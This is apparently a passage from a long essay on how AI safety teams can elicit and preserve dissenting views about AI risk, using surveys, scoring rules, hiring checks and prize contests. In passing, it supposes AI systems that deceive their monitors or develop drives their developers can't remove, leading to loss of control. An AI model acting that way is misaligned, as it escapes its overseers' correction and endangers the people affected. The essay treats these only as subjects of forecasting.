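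*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that asking the same panel repeatedly may help separate real changes of view from noise. It leaves open whether timelines have recently shortened because of evidence or because of an old tendency to place AGI roughly 15 to 25 years away. Someone who always expects AGI in 20 years will move her date back a year every year without learning anything, so a team should record both the date and how many years away it is.

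### An hour of argument

A new hire on a safety team will often hear the case for AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares an audience's views before and after about an hour of it at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of MIRI and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. He then talked for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Attendees answered the same anonymous questions before and after the event. About 180 people came, and Kestin and Soares could match both sets of answers for 89 of them.

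The average probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved from the 40–60% bin to the 60–80% bin, which overstates the change, since 61% of people gave the same answer as before. The effect depended heavily on how much people had already heard about the arguments.

| Previous familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
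| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Two people account for the whole decline among the self-described experts, so it is weak evidence that argument makes experts less worried. The clearer pattern across the other groups suggests that an applicant who is sceptical because she has never heard the arguments may not stay sceptical for long. One who knows them well and still disagrees is more likely to keep her view. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration fit this description, and they hardly changed their views in eight weeks. Before giving much weight to an applicant's credence, an interviewer could ask her to state the best case against her own view.

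The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The audience was self-selected, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous survey. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If none of them changed their minds, the share who became more worried falls from 33% to 22%. There was no comparison group, and the two men who ran the event also analysed the results.

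The answer bins also make the survey poorly suited to studying sceptics. Someone who went from 0.1% to 4% would have stayed in the "under 5%" bin and counted as unchanged, though her estimate had risen fortyfold. The second survey came straight after the event, so nobody knows whether the newcomers were still more worried a month later.

### Sounding like the team

Colleagues can influence a newcomer for years, and email archives allow researchers to watch some of this happen. Srivastava, Goldberg and colleagues (2018), in *Enculturation Trajectories*, analysed 10.24 million internal emails that 601 employees of a mid-sized US technology firm exchanged over five years. They sorted words into 64 categories, such as pronouns, negations and swearing, which capture style more than subject matter. For each employee and month, they compared the mix of categories in the emails she sent (O) with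 the mix in those she received (I). Their measure of the difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JS(O, I) = ½ KL(O ‖ M) + ½ KL(I ‖ M),

where M is the average of the two mixes and KL is the divergence used earlier to score cruxes. It is zero when an employee writes exactly as her colleagues write to her. Cultural fit is the negative logarithm of this number, so a higher score means more similar language.

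On average, new employees started well below the firm's average fit and reached it by the end of their first year. Employees with very low fit had a 46% chance of being forced out within three years, four times the chance for those with median fit. Employees with very high fit had a 48% chance of becoming managers within three years, about one and a half times the chance for those with median fit. These are correlations, and people who are good at their jobs may also be good at picking up how colleagues write. Still, a newcomer who noticed the pattern would have good reason to blend in.

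None of this shows that the newcomers came to believe what their colleagues believed. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that they observed behaviour, not thought, and that some people put on a façade. A sceptic about AI risk could learn to write "we" and swear as often as everyone else while still keeping her P(doom) at 1%.

Doyle, Srivastava and colleagues (2017), in *Alignment at Work*, tried to measure more directly what employees had absorbed. They noted that the divergence measure is symmetric, so it can't distinguish a newcomer who adapts to her colleagues from colleagues who adapt to her. Using 407,779 pairs of messages and replies from the same firm, they measured how often an employee uses a type of word when the message she is answering doesn't contain it, and how much more she uses it when the message does. They treat the first as a sign that she has internalised the group's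 norms, and the second as adjusting to the other person. However, someone who has fully internalised a group's way of writing may still reject its forecasts.

*Two-Sided Cultural Fit*, a study of emails and surveys from a mid-sized technology firm, links conformity in language to understanding an organisation's norms, and voluntary departure to whether a person shares its values. If the same applies to beliefs about AI, dissenters may sound like everyone else until they resign. Their departure would then move the team's average view towards the majority's without anybody having changed their mind.

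### Checking whether the dissent is still there

A leader can't reliably judge what a dissenter thinks from how they sound in meetings, so she needs a private record of their views. Everyone on the team could write down their probabilities for the same few events every six months, with the deadlines and conditions fixed, and send them to someone who has no say over their pay or promotion. The leader should avoid circulating the answers between rounds. Forecasters using the Delphi method circulate answers anonymously to build consensus, which this team is trying not to manufacture.

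The record is more informative if people also write down the likelihood ratio they assign to each major result. Suppose a team starts the year with a 20% probability of catastrophe and its new hire starts with 1%. They all agree that the year's results were twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't.

| | Team | New hire | Gap in points | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 1% | 19 | 25 |
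| Expected from the evidence alone | 33% | 2% | 31 | 25 |
| Recorded a year later | 33% | 5% | 28 | 9.5 |

The disagreement has grown from 19 to 28 percentage points, but the ratio of odds has fallen by more than half. The new hire has changed her view much more than the evidence she recorded can explain. The rest of the change could be due to her colleagues' influence, noise, or something persuasive she read at home. The leader should ask her which before concluding that pressure from the team changed her mind.

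Comparing the private record with what people say in meetings would also show whether the dissenter has kept her view but stopped voicing it. In that case, hiring another sceptic wouldn't help, because the new hire would probably learn to keep quiet too.

Organisations could separate the influence of colleagues from that of events by putting the same questions to sceptical applicants whom they nearly hired. Both groups would see the same year's AI news, but only the hires would work with the team. If the hires moved towards the team's view and the others didn't, colleagues would be the most likely cause. Detecting this would take many hires, and the near-hires might have joined other teams with strong opinions. No study has yet tracked researchers' private credences about AI risk from before they joined a team until years afterwards, so nobody knows whether a dissenting view is likely to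 last six months or ten years.

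## Whether applicants can fake a dissenting view

Some new hires who seem to adopt their team's view may never have disagreed with it. When getting a job depends on holding a belief, applicants who don't hold it have a reason to say they do, so the employer learns less from what applicants say.

Suppose a safety team advertises for someone who doubts its main assumption. Of its 100 applicants, 20 truly doubt it and say so. If a quarter of the other 80 pretend to doubt it too, 40 people claim to dissent and half of them are genuine. If half of the 80 pretend, the genuine share falls to a third of 60.

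The likelihood ratio of an applicant's claim to dissent is 1 divided by the share of non-dissenters who pretend to dissent. It is 4 if a quarter of them pretend and 2 if half do. If they all pretend, it is 1, and the team might as well choose at random.

| Applicants who truly dissent | Share of the others who pretend | Genuine share of those who claim to dissent |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 50% |
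| 20% | 50% | 33% |
| 5% | 25% | 17% |
| 5% | 50% | 10% |

Pretence does the most damage when a view is rare, which is also when a team is most likely to advertise for it.

### Faking on personality tests

Nobody appears to have measured how often job applicants fake beliefs about AI. The nearest evidence comes from personality tests that employers use in hiring. *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (Birkeland, Manson and colleagues, 2006) combined 33 studies that compared job applicants with non-applicants. Applicants scored 0.45 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness and 0.44 higher on emotional stability, but only 0.13 higher on openness and 0.11 higher on extraversion. A gap of 0.45 puts the average applicant above about two thirds of non-applicants. For some jobs, such as sales, the largest gaps were on different traits, which suggests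 that applicants exaggerate whatever traits they think the job requires.

Part of the gap could be real, since applicants and non-applicants are different people. Hu and Connelly (2021), in *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests*, avoided this problem by combining 20 studies in which the same people took a test once as applicants and once with little at stake. They found that people still scored moderately higher as applicants. ITB Academic Tests' *Does faking make personality assessments useless in higher education admissions?* (2026) gives the differences they found as 0.59 standard deviations for conscientiousness and 0.44 for extraversion.

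An average can't show how many people fake. *Do applicants fake?* retested people who had applied for a job, this time asking them to answer honestly. Between 30% and 50% had inflated their scores when they applied, depending on the confidence interval used. If the same proportion of non-dissenters pretended to dissent, about 33% to 45% of the claimed dissenters in the first example would be genuine.

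Faking also makes the tests worse at predicting job performance. *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low‐Stakes and High‐Stakes Employment Settings* (Loy, Christiansen and colleagues) found that the correlation fell from 0.27 in low-stakes settings to 0.12 in high-stakes ones in matched studies, but only from 0.17 to 0.13 in unmatched studies. *Evaluating the Impact of Faking on the Criterion‐Related Validity of Personality Assessments* (Speer, Delacruz and colleagues) compared 80 pairs of honest and motivated samples and found that the tests kept 64% to 72% of their predictive power. The two analyses disagree about the size of the loss, but both found that the tests still have some predictive power.

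### From traits to beliefs

These results don't measure how often applicants fake beliefs. Someone who rates herself as slightly more punctual than she is may not think of it as lying, but a researcher who is worried about AI risk and claims to find it absurd must know she is lying. She may also have to defend the claim in an interview. These differences could make faking a belief less common than faking a trait.

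Other evidence suggests that applicants would be willing to fake a dissenting view. In *Faking to Fit in*, Roulin and Krings (2020) ran six studies of whether applicants tailor their answers to an employer's culture. According to their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, about 1,500 US adults read about a company's culture and took a personality test as if they were applying there, then took the same test honestly a few weeks later. When the company was competitive, they described themselves as less humble, less forgiving and less honest as applicants than they did later. People who would present themselves as less honest to get a job would probably also claim to be sceptical about AI.

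Applicants can also easily fake an answer to a single question about P(doom), because it asks directly for their estimate. Birkeland and colleagues found much larger differences between applicants and non-applicants on tests that measured the main personality traits directly than on tests that measured them indirectly.

Successful faking also harms the employer more when it concerns a belief, because a person who pretends to dissent lacks the real dissenter's motive to look for evidence. Roulin and Krings and ITB Academic Tests both point out that a person who works out what a company wants and adapts to it may have social skills that are useful in the job, but those skills don't replace the motive.

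Employers have had little success in catching fakers. ITB Academic Tests reports weak or inconsistent results from detecting faking with scales that measure claims of implausible virtue, questions about things that don't exist, and machine learning. Warnings reduce faking by about 0.31 standard deviations, and people fake less when they have to choose between equally attractive statements. ITB Academic Tests therefore recommends preventing faking rather than trying to detect it.

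The simplest way to prevent applicants from faking their beliefs is to hide which answer the team wants. The team could advertise an ordinary research post and ask every applicant the same questions. Most people would guess that a safety team prefers colleagues who are worried about AI, so those who faked would mostly exaggerate their worry. An applicant who still put the risk at 1% would be more believable. The team would hire fewer people who faked scepticism but would overlook sceptics who hid their doubts, and the method would stop working once applicants learned that the team was looking for sceptics.

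### Paying for honest forecasts

An employer could also pay applicants for accurate forecasts under a proper scoring rule. Let q be the probability an applicant states, and let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A quadratic rule with a maximum payment of $1,000 pays

$1,000 × [1 − (x − q)²].

If her true credence is p, she expects the squared error to be

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

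She can't change p(1 − p), which reflects her own uncertainty. The other term is the cost of misreporting, and it is zero only if she states q = p, so honesty maximises her expected payment.

The job is worth far more to an applicant than the payment. An applicant whose real estimate is 20% but who states 1% loses an expected $1,000 × 0.19², or about $36. If pretending raised the expected value of her application by $10,000, the maximum payment would have to be about $277,000 to make honesty worthwhile. The rule is even worse at separating sceptics from one another, because someone whose real estimate is 0.1% but who states 1% loses an expected eight cents.

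Payment for events in 2100 has further problems. At an interest rate of 3% a year, $1,000 due in 74 years is worth about $112 today, so the $36 penalty shrinks to about $4. Most applicants would not live to collect it. And if the event is human extinction, nobody can collect anything when it happens. The applicant then expects

$1,000 × (1 − p)(1 − q²),

which is largest at q = 0 whatever she believes. A rule that rewards honesty about ordinary events would give everybody a reason to deny the risk of extinction.

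Scoring works better for questions the team can settle soon, such as what share of deception attempts a monitoring tool will catch in next month's test. But the team may learn little from the answers about an applicant's long-run views, since Zhang and colleagues found no link between researchers' forecasts of nearer milestones and their forecasts of human-level AI.

### Scoring people against one another

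If nobody can check a forecast against reality in time, an organiser can compare it with other people's forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a method in which the organiser divides people with good forecasting records into two groups and pays each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. A forecaster who expects the others to be careful and unbiased should predict that they will get close to the truth, so her best strategy is to look for the truth herself. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock) recommends the method for questions about existential risk.

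Karger, Monrad and colleagues recruited 1,284 people online to forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, less than a month ahead. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, another competed for prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third entered a random draw. The first two groups were about equally accurate on the main measure, and both beat the third. But the superforecasters on the panel were also competing to be accurate about real outcomes, whereas a panel forecasting extinction by 2100 can't be scored against the outcome for decades.

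The method is also badly suited to finding dissenters. In the model that Karger and colleagues use, a forecaster cares about both being right and matching the others, so her best answer is a weighted average of her own estimate and the answer she expects from them. A sceptic who believes 1% but expects a median of 20% should answer about 15% if matching matters three times as much to her as being right. A larger prize would move her further from her real view. Karger and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that everyone's evidence is an unbiased guide to the truth. Under that assumption, a forecaster expects the others to reach the same estimate as she does, but a dissenter knows that they won't.

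Two friends in different groups could also agree on a number in advance and skip the research. Karger and colleagues suggest keeping the groups anonymous, watching how people reason, or using more than two groups. These measures wouldn't stop people who have never met from giving the same well-known number. If everyone in AI safety knows that 10% is a respectable answer, they can all give it and collect the prize whatever they believe.

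Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, designed a rule that doesn't favour the consensus. Each person answers a question and predicts how common each answer will be. The score for an answer is

log(share of people who gave it / geometric mean of the predicted shares),

so an answer earns points if it is more common than people predicted. Respondents earn further points for accurate predictions.

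The rule relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. Suppose everybody starts out thinking that the share of sceptics in a large group is equally likely to be 10% or 30%. A sceptic takes her own scepticism as a sign that the figure is 30%, so she expects a share of 25%. A non-sceptic expects about 19%. The sceptic therefore thinks most people will underestimate how common her view is. The table shows each person's expected score for each answer, using natural logarithms and assuming everyone else is honest.

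| | Claims to be a sceptic | Claims not to be |
|---|---|---|
| Really a sceptic | +0.12 | −0.07 |
| Not a sceptic | −0.20 | +0.01 |

Each applicant does best by telling the truth, even though the sceptic knows she is in the minority. But this depends on both starting with the same beliefs about the group, and people with dissenting priors may not. Honesty is also guaranteed to be best only for an applicant who thinks the others are honest. If she believes most applicants will give the fashionable answer, she may do better by giving it too.

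Applicants can also defeat the rule by colluding. Suppose 10% of a group are sceptics and everyone predicts 10%. If another 10% of the group secretly agree to claim scepticism while still predicting 10%, sceptical answers become twice as common as predicted, and everyone who gives one scores log 2, or 0.69.

Under Prelec's method, as under the quadratic rule, applicants who don't collude may still value the job more than the reward for honesty. The method is better suited to an anonymous poll of an existing team, where nobody gets a job by answering in a particular way.

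### Evidence from before the job existed

A dissenting view is harder to fake if the applicant published it before she knew about the job. Suppose 60% of genuine dissenters published their view at least two years before the advertisement, and 5% of pretenders did, perhaps because they have since changed their minds. A genuine dissenter is then 12 times as likely as a pretender to have published that early. If half of the applicants who claim to dissent are genuine, 92% of those who published that early will be genuine. If only a third are genuine, the figure falls to 86%.

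The test would reject some genuine dissenters. At these invented rates it would reject 40% of them, most of them probably junior people who have had little reason to publish forecasts. An interviewer should also read an applicant's whole record, because someone who has posted many forecasts over the years can pick out whichever one suits the job.

Past work can be stronger evidence of dissent than a forecast, because it takes more time. An applicant may have spent two years on a project that makes sense only if the team is wrong. But that may have been the only project with funding, so it helps to ask who chose it and what else she could have done.

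If an applicant has neither a record nor relevant work, an interviewer can ask for her cruxes and conditional forecasts, then check whether the numbers are consistent. Suppose she puts the chance of catastrophe by 2050 at 2%. Later she gives a 30% chance that by 2050 AI systems will develop drives their developers can't remove, and a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2050 if they do. Those answers imply a risk of at least 6%. She may have invented her 2%, but honest people make such mistakes too, as one sceptic in the adversarial collaboration did.

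Passing the test doesn't prove sincerity either, because a well-informed person can describe a view she rejects, as people on both sides of that collaboration did. An applicant could also ask an AI model to prepare a consistent set of forecasts. The interviewer can make faking harder by describing an unpublished result and asking how it would change the applicant's estimates, though a quick thinker could still bluff. The test mainly screens out people who haven't thought much about the view they claim.

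A sincere dissenter can also start pretending after she is hired. In a *New York Times* opinion piece quoted on TaxProf Blog, Jennifer Morton of the University of Pennsylvania argues against hiring professors for their conservative views. She says that someone whose salary and prospects depend on a political position would be smart to avoid people and publications that might change their mind. A sceptic on an AI safety team would face the same pressure if she thought she would lose her job by being persuaded. Her manager should tell her at the start that she won't, and judge her by the errors she finds.

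### Public and private statements

People who already work at AI companies also have reasons to misstate their beliefs. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. About 100 million people saw his posts, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). In one of them, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he claimed that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private.

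Several current and former employees of AI companies publicly supported part of Coxon's account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said Coxon was correct that people there believe AI could kill everyone, and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Anna Wang, also at Anthropic, called the sentiment common among her peers. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone. These statements are good evidence that some researchers are very worried, but much weaker evidence that executives tell reporters one thing and colleagues another. That claim still rests on Coxon's account of conversations that outsiders can't check.

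There is better evidence that Coxon himself was sincere. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon gave up his equity to leave, and Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, reports that he left two months before his stock options would have vested. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, wrote that he would give up his own equity for a 1% better chance of humanity surviving. He may well mean it, but saying so is much weaker evidence than doing it. Giving up money shows that a person holds a belief strongly, though not that the belief is right or that he has described his colleagues accurately.

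If Coxon is right, public records understate how worried some people at AI companies are. A hiring team that relied on these records could mistake a pessimist who keeps quiet for a sceptic, or miss a sceptic at a safety organisation who keeps her doubts to herself. A public statement is more informative when it goes against the speaker's interests, so an AI executive who admits to being frightened, or a safety researcher who says the risk is tiny, is more credible than one who says what their employer would like to hear.

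Researchers could test Coxon's claim by asking executives for anonymous credences and comparing the group's answers with its members' public statements. The executives would have to trust that nobody could identify them, which would be difficult because there are so few of them.

### Paying for arguments instead

A team that wants opposing arguments can offer a prize for them without hiring anyone. It then matters less whether the writer believes the argument, because judges can assess the written reasoning. Two funders have offered large prizes of this kind.

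In September 2022 the Future Fund, a grant-maker backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes for changing its mind about AI. Beckstead, who announced the competition, published his own probability estimates as the starting point. He gave a 20% chance that AGI would be developed by 2043 and a 60% chance by 2100. Assuming AGI arrived by 2070, he gave a 15% chance that loss of control would cause extinction or drastically curtail humanity's potential. The table shows which changes to that last figure would have won a prize.

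| New credence, starting from 15% | Prize | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | $500,000 | 3.1 |
| 7% | $500,000 | 1/2.3 |
| Above 75% | $1.5 million | More than 17 |
| Below 3% | $1.5 million | Less than 1/5.7 |

By this measure, a sceptic needed a weaker argument than a pessimist to win the top prize. Beckstead conceded that the terms might encourage people to hold views different from his. To balance this, the fund offered $200,000 for a new standard reference on any of the questions, even if the work didn't change anyone's mind. The fund would judge the entries itself. Because entrants might doubt that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit a mistake, a panel of superforecasters would also look for deserving entries the fund had missed.

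The competition never got a fair test, because FTX filed for bankruptcy and the Future Fund's staff resigned. Beckstead wrote that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid.

Open Philanthropy (2023) ran a smaller successor with six prizes totaling $225,000. Essays had to address the probability either of AGI by 2043 or of an existential catastrophe from loss of control if AGI arrived by 2070. The judges' answers ranged from about 10% to 45% on the first question and from about 5% to 50% on the second. Open Philanthropy kept the judges' names secret so that entrants couldn't tailor essays to one person's beliefs. Two thirds of the marks depended on whether an essay raised considerations that changed a judge's beliefs, and the rest on whether it clarified the concepts.

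*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reports that the contest drew 135 entries. One first prize went to an essay arguing that interest rates show markets don't expect transformative AI within 30 years, and the other to an essay arguing that evolution is no evidence for a sudden leap in AI capabilities that would break alignment. Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its 2022 tournament, which Open Philanthropy called the best recent challenge to its own views on AI.

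Some readers took the list of winners as a sign that Open Philanthropy had become less worried. Schukraft replied that the winning essays hadn't collectively moved the judges' views "a ton". He added that the contest was meant to find the best challenges, so the winners were unsurprisingly more sceptical than the judges. The judges' views may have moved little because they already knew the arguments, found them weak, or were reluctant to change their minds. The announcement didn't give the judges' credences from before and after the judging, which would at least have shown how far each judge moved. Organisers of future contests could easily collect them.

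Contests seem better suited to testing broad assumptions, such as when AGI will arrive, because outsiders can challenge these using public evidence. An essayist can't find a bug in a team's unpublished code or object when the team misreads next month's results. The team needs a reviewer with access to its work for that, though she could be a contractor. A contest could also help the team find her, because someone who has written the best case against its assumptions has shown that she understands them, whether or not she believes all of it.

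### Whether employers may ask

UK law allows employers to ask applicants for their credences, but normally forbids rejecting someone because of a protected belief. The Equality Act 2010 protects philosophical beliefs as well as religious ones, and in *Grainger plc v Nicholson* (2009) the Employment Appeal Tribunal set out five conditions that a belief must meet. The person must genuinely hold it. It must be a belief, not an opinion based on the information currently available. It must concern a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and behaviour. It must be cogent, serious, cohesive and important. It must also be worthy of respect in a democratic society, compatible with human dignity and not in conflict with other people's fundamental rights. The tribunal held that a belief in man-made climate change and the moral duties that follow from it could qualify. An applicant's 3% credence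 in an AI catastrophe probably wouldn't, especially if she would revise it in response to new experiments, but a moral conviction that nobody should build superintelligence might. The Act also protects people who lack a particular belief, so favouring sceptics could be as legally risky as favouring people who are worried about AI. A team would reduce its legal risk if it asked for forecasts of specific results and kept moral convictions out of the interview.
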